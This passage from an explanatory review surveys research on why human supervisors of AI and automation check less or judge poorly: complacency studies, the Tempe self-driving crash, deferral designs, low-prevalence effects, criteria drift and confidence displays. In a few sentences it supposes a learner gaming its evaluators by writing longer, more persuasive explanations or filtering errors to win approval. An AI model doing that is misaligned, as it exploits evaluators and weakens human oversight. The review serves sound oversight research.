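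To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 job applications each, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a correct answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75%, or no AI. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters received feedback on 12 practice applications, eight of them with the AI, but no feedback on the 32 that counted. More accurate recruiters earned larger bonuses, up to $20.

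Recruiters with the 85% AI followed it more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each application. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent more time and clicked on more information than any other group, including recruiters without AI. Part of the gap therefore came from the weaker AI prompting extra effort rather than the stronger AI reducing it.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The economist Jason Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), reads the results as 72.3% correct without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The one-point difference between the two AIs was not statistically significant. It was significant, but according to Collins only barely, on a second measure that also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision. The descriptions of the two AIs also differed in more than accuracy, which could have caused some of the effect.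 One AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some".

Collins's more damaging point is that anyone who had followed the 85% AI without thinking would have been right 85% of the time, about ten points more than the recruiters managed. When the recruiters overrode it, they usually made things worse. For this task the model's assumption about human effort was false, and the recruiters with the better AI would have been more accurate if they had put in even less effort. The experiment gives good evidence that people put in less effort with a better AI than with a worse one, but little evidence that this reduces accuracy.

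Experience didn't protect against the effect here either. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker AI, but worse with the better and perfect AIs. Dell'Acqua attributes this to the experienced recruiters being more willing to depart from the AI's advice. Neither imperfect AI learned during the experiment or was trained on the recruiters' decisions.

### Programmers who were sure the code was fine

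Tasks involving gauges and résumés are very different from supervising an AI agent. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful evaluation. Interviewees checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake and when the AI had done well before. One described examining the system's work at first and then deciding to let it do the job. Some knew they weren't checking carefully, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only afterwards, typically when something went wrong. One said it "snapped me out of it" when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

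In the main study, 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, its code had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks but broke one of the stated requirements. In the remaining two, its code visibly failed the checks. The instructions stated that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code. The team recorded prompts, edits, tests, keystrokes and time, and tracked gaze with smart glasses and heart activity with a watch. After each task, they asked participants how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked.

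Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 failures, the programmer did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But often the checking could not have revealed the defect, for instance because the programmer only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing only charges and cancellations would not have revealed this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have, since the balance should have been zero. Of the 43 remaining defects, 29 survived because the programmer never ran a check aimed at the task's particular risks. In another five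 cases the programmer tested for the wrong risk, in five more they produced evidence of the defect but misread it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect but not the other, and on a five-point scale they rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right. They could tell when they had checked less than usual, but this barely reduced their confidence in the code, so an employer who asks evaluators how confident they are will learn little about what they missed. Gaze and heart measurements did not reliably identify the failures either. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 when they did not.

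It is less clear whether this is complacency. Four of the six first drafts were defective, so the agent had not usually been right, and the study did not compare it with a more or less reliable one. Some defects were also hard to find. The rate at which participants fixed them ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and rose with Python skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

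Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success may have made them less careful again, but the second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Participants also improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. This feedback may have helped, but so may practice. The researchers had prepared the defects in advance, and participants' approvals did not train the agent.

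### The crash in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents and publishes its findings on their probable cause. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines a fatal crash that happened while a person was supervising a system still under development.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself around an established test route in Tempe, Arizona, for Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The car had been in autonomous mode for about 19 minutes when a 49-year-old woman began to push a bicycle across the road ahead, away from any crosswalk. The driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and at its speed of 45 mph the car would cover about 110 metres in that time.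 The system never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the braking its design allowed could not prevent one. Uber had not given the system emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash, and relied on the operator to brake instead.

A camera inside the car showed the operator looking down for a long time towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience, and described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

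The investigators also blamed Uber for not adequately recognising the risk of complacency, not developing effective ways to counter it, and overseeing its operators ineffectively. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, which made the operator's attention a critical safeguard when the driving system failed. According to Streetsblog, which cites Bloomberg, Uber had cut the number of test drivers per car from two to one five months earlier. A second driver might have noticed the first looking down, although the review's finding about teams is a reason not to count on it. The car already had a camera that recorded the operator's gaze, so Uber could have looked for such lapses before anyone was hurt.

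The case shows that a supervisor's attention can fail when a life is at stake, even when everyone involved expects the system to make mistakes, which a laboratory study can't show. The recordings also make the sequence of events unusually clear. But investigators examined this drive because it ended in a death, so we can't infer from it how many other operators looked away without consequence or stayed alert. It also doesn't show that automation caused the distraction, because people also look at their phones in cars they drive themselves. To estimate the effect of automation, researchers would have to compare how often the same operators look away with the system on and off. The car's engineers were still developing the system, but the crash provides no evidence that the operator's lapses had shaped its behaviour.

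Organisations still tend to treat a supervisor's presence as a safeguard without measuring what the supervisor does. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and warned that an operator's presence does not establish human oversight. They left open how to show that people can supervise such systems, because that would require studies of human operators, which their review did not cover.

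### When checking less is the right decision

It can be sensible to check less. Let e be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check would find the error, L the cost of missing it and k the cost of the check. Checking pays when

e · d · L > k.

Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error takes two hours to repair. The check saves time only if more than about 5% of outputs are wrong, so checking every output of a more reliable system wastes time. If a missed error takes a 40-hour week to repair, the threshold drops to about one output in 400. In Tempe, watching the road took very little effort and the possible loss was enormous, so this reasoning doesn't justify looking away.

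The recruiter in Dell'Acqua's model is rational in this sense. With the more precise AI, errors rise from 10 to 16 per 1,000, but the recruiter saves the effort of examining almost 400 candidates and is better off overall. Several of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly, and one programmer in the main study said the tasks had seemed too unimportant to deserve more work. A low rate of checking, or a code reviewer's high approval rate, therefore doesn't by itself show complacency.

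The two explanations make different predictions, though. A rational evaluator should check more when errors become more frequent or more harmful, and less when checking becomes harder. An experiment could announce such changes, deduct pay for missed errors and time spent checking, and compare how often people check with the schedule that would earn them the most. It should count checks as well as missed errors, because people can miss rare errors even when looking straight at them. If evaluators check no more often after being told that the error rate has risen, the effort of checking can't explain their behavior.

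In the flight simulation, the variable-reliability group caught more failures without responding more slowly or doing measurably worse at steering or fuel management. The constant-reliability group could apparently have done the same, so neglecting the gauges did not improve its performance on the other tasks. It may have saved mental effort, which the experiment did not account for.

People can also act rationally on false beliefs. In the simulation, a failure that a participant missed cleared itself after ten seconds without any message. Someone who rarely checked would therefore see few failures, and could reasonably conclude that the computer was more reliable than it was and that they could check even less. Telling participants about their misses would separate the explanations. If they then checked more, they had misjudged the machine. If not, either they don't think checking is worth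 it or they are acting out of habit. The confidence of the programmers who left defects in place suggests misjudgment, since someone who had knowingly traded accuracy for time should have been less sure of the result.

Even a well-informed evaluator may check too little when their judgments train a learner. The evaluator puts in the effort of each check, while the developer and later users suffer much of the harm from a missed error. Missing an error also rewards the learner for producing it. Retraining can change the error rate between batches, so a level of checking that was right for last month's model may be wrong for the current one.

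## Experiments on which cases the learner sends

People check less when they rarely find anything by checking. A learner that picks its own queries influences how often checking finds something, how hard the cases are, and what the evaluator is told about why a case was sent. Researchers have varied each of these in experiments with people, usually in a single session and with an AI that didn't change.

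### Cases that are hard for people too

Active learning selects cases the model is uncertain about. This works well if people find those cases easy, but often they don't. In DeepMind's fact-checking study, raters were about nine percentage points less accurate on the sentences that the AI would have deferred. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found a wider gap with photographs from wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. Participants saw only images on which a model was unsure whether an animal was present, chosen so that the model was right on about half of them. Those who did not see the model's answer were right on 66.3% of the images it had classified correctly, but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is about chance.

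Hard cases also take longer. Herde and colleagues give the example of deciding whether biomedical articles are relevant to a research topic, where the time per article depends on its length, its complexity and the reader. A method that halves the number of labels may therefore save much less than half the labour. Annotators may also be reluctant to answer when they are tired or a query is complex.

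There is little direct evidence on how a long run of such queries affects people. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, simulated annotators whose mood and fatigue varied over the day, and used software to choose who labelled each case. Labelling errors fell when the software took mood and fatigue into account. But the simulation assumed that fatigue worsened performance, by 2% in some runs and 4% in others, so it shows how such software could reduce errors under that assumption, not how fatigue affects real annotators.

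### Choosing questions that people can answer

A learner can choose its questions partly by how hard they are for the human to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that learn a person's preferences by showing two movements and asking which is better. For example, a household robot might be learning how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate, with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely at the start. The question that best splits the range is whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A reliable answer would eliminate half the possibilities, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart.

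Bıyık and colleagues prove that a popular method, *volume removal*, has a worse flaw. Its formula gives the highest possible score to a question that offers two identical movements. The method scores questions higher when the robot cannot predict the answer, and nobody can predict an arbitrary choice between identical options.

They recommend choosing the question with the highest *information gain*:

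I = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | ω, Q)],

where Q is the question, q the answer, and ω a set of numbers describing the person's preferences. H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty that active learning also uses, and E is an average over the preferences the person might have. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty when answering.

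Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to both answers, so the first term is 1 bit. If the person would have to guess, the second term is also 1 bit and the robot gains nothing by asking. If the person would choose the option that fits their preferences 90% of the time, the gain is 0.53 bits. Suppose the robot can predict the answer to another question with 80% confidence, and the person can answer it with certainty. The gain is then 0.72 bits, so the robot should ask that question instead, even though it is less uncertain about the answer, because the person's answer is more reliable.

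The researchers tested both methods on 15 people with simulations of a car and a ball-tossing robot, and on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced them. People rated the information-gain questions easier on every task. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. There is no answer key for a person's preferences, so the researchers could count wrong answers only with simulated users. These users gave fewer wrong answers to the information-gain questions, especially early on.

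People's answers trained the robot, but the experiment did not test whether the people changed. The formula could not have represented such a change because, like the reward model of Christiano and colleagues, it assumes that people choose in the same way from the first question to the last. Bıyık and colleagues let the designer subtract a penalty from each question's gain, and suggest that the penalty could reflect how many similar questions the person has already seen. This could discourage tiring sequences. But the robot still chooses one question at a time without considering later ones, so it would never ask a question because the practice would make the person a better judge.

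Questions that are easy in this sense differ from the easy cases that made the evaluator careless in the two-round example, because the robot favours questions whose answers it cannot yet predict. The person therefore cannot answer well by always giving the same response.

### When errors become rare

A filter can also change the share of errors among the cases an evaluator sees. Psychologists call this share *prevalence* and have studied it mainly in *visual search*, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first reported this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005.

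*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched once with targets on 1–30% of trials and once with targets on roughly half. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Sensitivity showed no reliable change (0.13 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37).

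The direction of the shift is much more certain than its average size, which may be an overestimate. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can mean that small studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data. The analysis also found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

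Wrong outputs are the targets for an evaluator looking for faults, so an evaluator who rarely meets one can be expected to become more lenient. Maximising accuracy requires some of this leniency. An evaluator with a d′ of 1.68 who uses the most accurate criterion catches about a third of the errors when one output in ten is wrong, but only about 3% when one in a hundred is. A learner that filters out most of its own mistakes before asking for approval could therefore leave its evaluator with little reason, on accuracy alone, to reject anything.

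The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases were positive. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work. Because the cases were the same, harder images can't explain the difference. But knowing that they were in a study could have made the radiologists more careful, so rarity may not explain all of the difference.

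*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a rival explanation, that people disengage more often when there is rarely anything to find. Disengagement would look partly like a moved criterion. Suppose someone who normally catches 80% of targets and raises false alarms on 20% of other cases stops looking a quarter of the time and answers "nothing there". The rates drop to 60% and 15%, which raises the criterion c from 0 to 0.39 but also lowers the sensitivity d′ from 1.68 to 1.29. If disengagement were the only cause, the combined studies should show a clearer loss of sensitivity than they do. It could still contribute, particularly in long and monotonous work.

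### When rarity makes people stricter

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to judge whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. People also began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to object to innocuous requests when unethical ones became rare. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it, nor did instructing and paying them to resist it.

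The criterion moved here too, but people came to need less evidence to put something in the rare category. An evaluator who reacted this way would reject more borderline outputs as the learner improved.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found that the direction in which rarity shifts people's judgments can depend on feedback. When people were told after each answer whether they were right, rarity made them more reluctant to report the rare category. Without feedback, they tended to widen the category. People who get feedback are told repeatedly that "nothing there" was correct, while people who don't may notice that they keep giving the same answer and wonder whether they are missing something.

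The widening is the less dependable of the two effects. Caruso and colleagues describe two more realistic tasks, spotting road hazards and telling cancerous blood cells from healthy ones, in which rarity raised the criterion with feedback but caused no reliable shift without it. The radiologists in the screening study seem not to fit this pattern, since hospitals rarely tell them at once whether a decision was right. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that feedback can determine the direction of the shift when people don't already know how common the target is. This may explain the radiologists' results, because they already know that cancer is rare in screening.

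### How long the shift lasts

Most prevalence experiments last a single session, but *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) followed people for up to six days. On a medical-image app, 803 users, from novices to doctors, judged whether skin lesions were melanomas, a type of cancer, or harmless moles, in blocks of 80 images. Melanomas made up either 20% or 50% of a block, and the app either gave feedback after every answer or gave none.

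After a block with feedback and few melanomas, people needed more evidence before calling a lesion cancerous in the next block, and after one with feedback and many melanomas they needed less, whatever the next block contained. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The shifts were small to moderate, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, and d′ barely changed. The shifts were as large in the second half of the next block as in the first and showed no sign of fading with time. The pattern remained among pairs of blocks separated by more than two hours, some of them by a day or more.

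Participants chose how many blocks to do and when, only about a sixth of the pairs were a day or more apart, and the app had almost no dermatologists. The experiment involved no AI, and nobody trained a system on the answers. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the mix of cases can teach people a criterion they carry into later work. Wolfe suggests that the mix people see in training could set their criterion on the job, especially if the job provides little feedback.

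If a learner sends evaluators mostly doubtful cases, many of them wrong, and later reveals the answers, the evaluators could therefore become stricter with ordinary outputs too. If it filters out most errors and also gives feedback, they could become more lenient.

If an evaluator gets no feedback and starts counting more things as errors, the developer may miss real progress. Suppose the evaluator catches 80% of wrong outputs and rejects 20% of correct ones, and the learner's share of wrong outputs then falls from 30% to 10%. If the evaluator's criterion stayed the same, the overall rejection rate would drop from 38% to 26%. But if the evaluator starts catching 89% of wrong outputs and rejecting 32% of correct ones, the rejection rate stays at about 38%, even though the evaluator's sensitivity (d′) is unchanged. Training on these judgments would also penalise many correct outputs.

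*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven manipulations that Wolfe and colleagues tried against the low-prevalence effect, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. Only inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they restored the criterion without changing sensitivity.

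### Telling people that the AI deferred

When an AI defers a case to a human, its designers must decide what to tell that person. Designers often predict the accuracy of a deferral system by combining the AI's answers with labels that people gave earlier without the AI. This assumes that people judge a deferred case as they would if no AI were involved.

Bondi and colleagues tested what to tell people when an AI defers to them. They recruited 198 people online and told them that an AI would help sort wildlife photographs and would defer on some of them. Each person then judged 80 images, all of which the AI had in fact deferred on. The screen showed only the AI's answer, only a notice that it had deferred, both, or neither, for 20 images each.

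People were right on 61.9% of images when they saw only the notice and 58.4% when they saw neither message. Showing the AI's answer tended to reduce accuracy, from 60.2% to 57.8% across all four conditions. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder. They did not analyse response times, which could have supported this explanation. Their accuracy figures do not show whether the notice improved sensitivity or moved a badly placed criterion closer to the middle.

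Showing the AI's answer hurt accuracy because people followed it more when it was wrong. Compared with seeing neither message, seeing only the answer raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on images the AI had classified correctly and lowered it by 8.7 points on the others. With the same two effects, showing the answer would help only if the AI was right on more than about 63% of the deferred images. In the full test collection it was right on 57.7% of them, so hiding the answer would still have been better, though by less than in the experiment. A stronger model or a different deferral rule could reverse this result. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the same pattern on every dataset.

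A hospital patient may have several conditions at once, so an AI can give a prediction for some and defer on others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. At least four physicians had reviewed each patient's records to establish the correct diagnoses.

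Every clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions and 134 to use a version that withheld the ones likely to do harm and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. To use this version, clinicians had to confirm that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A deployed system would choose less well without the known diagnoses.

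The table gives the results for the conditions on which the AI's predictions were mostly wrong.

| | Clinician alone | AI's predictions shown | AI's predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions present but left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Conditions absent but treated anyway | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them recovered five, and the remaining seven-point gap was not statistically significant. Unnecessary treatment returned almost to its original level, but clinicians still left significantly more conditions untreated than when working alone. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake for this illness.

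If the clinicians had only become more reluctant to treat, they would also have given fewer unnecessary treatments. They gave about as many as when working alone, which looks more like a loss of sensitivity. Putting the average rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.75 for clinicians alone and 0.43 when the AI deferred. These figures are rough because they pool different clinicians and conditions, and the confidence intervals around the rates are wide.

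Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Despite the instructions, clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. The conditions the AI did mention may also have come to mind more easily and crowded out the others.

A third possible explanation for the rise in untreated conditions is the order of the cases. Clinicians always judged the cases without AI first, and they may have been less thorough with later patients. The rise was nearly the same whether they saw wrong predictions or a deferral, which fits this explanation, but the study had no group that judged all nine cases without AI. However, deferral raised the rate of untreated conditions by only two points among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 points among the other 181, and tiredness should have affected both groups. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced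 users were also older and more often physicians.

The two deferral studies can both be right because Bondi and colleagues compared different messages among people who already knew they were working with an AI, while Jabbour and colleagues compared deferral with work before any AI appeared. The AI in the wildlife study also had only one answer to withhold, so no other prediction on the screen could draw people's attention away from it. Each study lasted one short session, so neither shows whether people learn to interpret deferrals correctly after a few weeks. Neither AI learned from the participants, but a system retrained on the clinicians' decisions would learn from labels that too often marked a real condition as absent.

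### Standards that change during grading

All these experiments compare people's answers with a fixed standard. But evaluators often start without a complete standard and work one out by looking at examples. Todd Kulesza and colleagues called this *concept evolution* in a 2014 paper on labelling for machine learning, which proposed a more structured way of labelling to support it.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar process, called *criteria drift*, in people grading the outputs of a language model. Nine software practitioners used a tool, EvalGen, to build automatic checks for a system that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. They gave outputs a thumbs up or down while GPT-4 wrote candidate checks, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their grades. It also chose which output to show next, based on an estimate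 of how likely each was to be bad.

Five of the nine participants changed their standards as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke this rule, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Another realised that a rule against hashtags did not settle whether the model could list "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike", and said that "it's hard to know until you see it". One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

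The model that wrote the outputs was fixed, but the grades shaped the checks that would judge its later outputs. If a grader's standard changes halfway through, the tool has to fit its checks to both standards. More grades don't solve this unless the grader revises the old ones, which several participants did.

Some of this drift is learning. The participant who noticed the problem with "#Nike" had found a gap in the rule that any sensible standard has to fill. The change from "all" to "most" is harder to judge. The original rule may have been stricter than the task required, or the participants may have lowered their standard because the model kept failing it. The new rule is better if most users would be content with an occasional common noun, and that would be true even for a model that never made the mistake. But if the only argument for the new rule is that the model often makes the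 mistake, supervisors could come to accept a fault just because the learner repeats it.

An experiment could separate these cases by randomly assigning graders to a model that often makes a certain mistake or to one that rarely does, then having everyone grade the same new outputs. A difference between the groups would not by itself show that either group was wrong, because graders who have seen the mistake more often may have learned to recognise it. But if they noticed it as reliably as the other group and objected to it less, exposure would have made them more tolerant. The researchers could then explain the mistake's consequences to both groups and see whether the difference disappeared.

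When the errors are factual, an answer key can show whether a changed standard is better. For matters of taste or purpose, the best available check may be to show people their old and new grades for the same output and ask which they stand by. But people may sincerely defend a standard that has shifted without their noticing, since participants in Levari and colleagues' experiments widened their categories even when they were warned and paid to stay consistent.

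EvalGen's users had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the users' standards, because the users were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs would prompt new changes. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover common errors and then regrade the earlier papers. An evaluator would also have to keep regrading if the learner changed every week.

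## Experiments on showing the AI's confidence and judgments

Evaluators who are unsure about a case often look at what the AI shows beside it, such as a verdict, a confidence percentage, a list of sources or an explanation. These displays can help people find errors, but they can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, and some of that effect lasts after the display is removed.

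### What readers infer from an explanation

A model that is right on 75% of questions and states 75% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the wrong answers. To be useful for that, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. This is commonly measured by the *area under the curve*, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

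*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared three language models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. The internal confidence came from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, and readers did not see it. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 75–78%, compared with only 59–60% for the readers' estimates. Under the bell-curve assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 for the readers. The ordinary explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' internal confidence.

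Readers also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers picked a roughly even spread of high-confidence and low-confidence answers, which left the models right on only about half of the questions. Someone who relied on a model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy here.

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw explanations of varying length that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Readers were much more confident in an answer when the wording expressed more certainty. Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. A learner rewarded for approval could therefore gain by writing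 longer explanations, whether or not its answers were right.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the responses where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. For these responses, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Readers' own answers were no more accurate, though, apparently because they lacked the knowledge to replace an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Evaluators who only have to accept or reject an output don't need to supply a better one, so wording that matches the model's confidence should help them more than it helped these participants.

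Even if a model communicated its confidence perfectly, users would still be limited by how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 79% for one method of estimating confidence, across 30 combinations of models and tasks. It also gives an example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. The model could cut that to 5% by withholding its least certain answers, but it would lose more than half of its correct answers.

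### Self-confidence that follows the AI's

Seeing an AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and education. Everyone made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI, then another 40 alone. They always stated their own prediction and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 cases (80%) and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was close to well calibrated. Without its help, participants were correct about 64% of the time.

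The researchers measured the gap between each person's average confidence and the AI's 80.4%. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much this gap had narrowed since the first 40 predictions.

| | While working with the AI | After the AI had left |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Without feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| With feedback after each prediction | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |

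People's self-confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it once they were working alone again. The shift was smaller for people who learned after each prediction whether they had been right. Li and colleagues suggest that feedback draws people's confidence towards their own accuracy instead. It made no measurable difference whether participants received the AI's advice, shared the decision with it or only watched it decide.

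Participants' confidence moved closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not change across the three stages. For most of them, the shift in confidence made calibration worse. During the stage with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence took them further from their own accuracy. For example, someone who is right 64% of the time and whose confidence rises from 70% to 76% goes from 6 to 12 points overconfident. Moving towards the AI's confidence improved calibration for the 25 people who were overconfident and more confident than the AI.

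In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 with the AI and 0.03 after the AI was removed, neither distinguishable from zero. If evaluators' confidence partly copies the AI's, a developer who gives more weight to their most confident ratings may be favoring ratings that are no better than the rest. In the groups where the human and the AI shared the decision, the final answer was that of whichever was more confident, and people with worse calibration made less accurate joint decisions.

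The experiment had no group that made all 120 predictions without an AI, so practice, rather than the AI, may have made people more confident. Most participants started below 80%, so any general rise would have brought them closer to the AI's confidence. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. This is some evidence against the practice explanation, but people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time anyway. A stronger test would randomly assign people to an AI with an average confidence of 60% or 80% and check whether their confidence still differed once they worked without it.

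The persistence was also measured only over minutes, since the whole session was meant to take half an hour. The AI was a fixed statistical model that was not trained on the participants' predictions.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

In DeepMind's fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's work to show to human raters. The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 it was least sure about. Human raters did better on those 280, so deferring to them on those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then asked whether the AI could still help people with those sentences.

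The study divided online raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. All raters could search the web. One group worked without the AI, and the other nine saw different parts of its output, which included search results, quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The table compares three groups on the 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
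|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure follows from the other two in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

Showing raters only the evidence the AI had found helped them when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Raters could still draw the right conclusion from a useful source when the AI had drawn the wrong one. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but did so much harm when it was wrong that the overall gain over unassisted work was not statistically significant. This harm is *over-reliance*, which means following the AI when it is wrong, in cases the rater would have judged correctly alone.

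The AI's confidence was low for every one of these sentences. Some raters saw it labelled as low, with a percentage, but still over-relied on the AI, whether the label came with the verdict alone or with the full reasoning as well. Where the AI was wrong, raters who saw only the verdict did worse than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Haste doesn't explain the over-reliance either, because raters spent longer on each sentence with any of the displays than without one. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI had got wrong, the bonus raised unassisted raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus.

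The finding of over-reliance is therefore fairly secure. The benefit of showing evidence alone is less secure, because its p-value was 0.023 and the researchers compared nine displays with unassisted work. Even if no display had any effect, a fair share of such studies would produce at least one result that strong by chance, in either direction.

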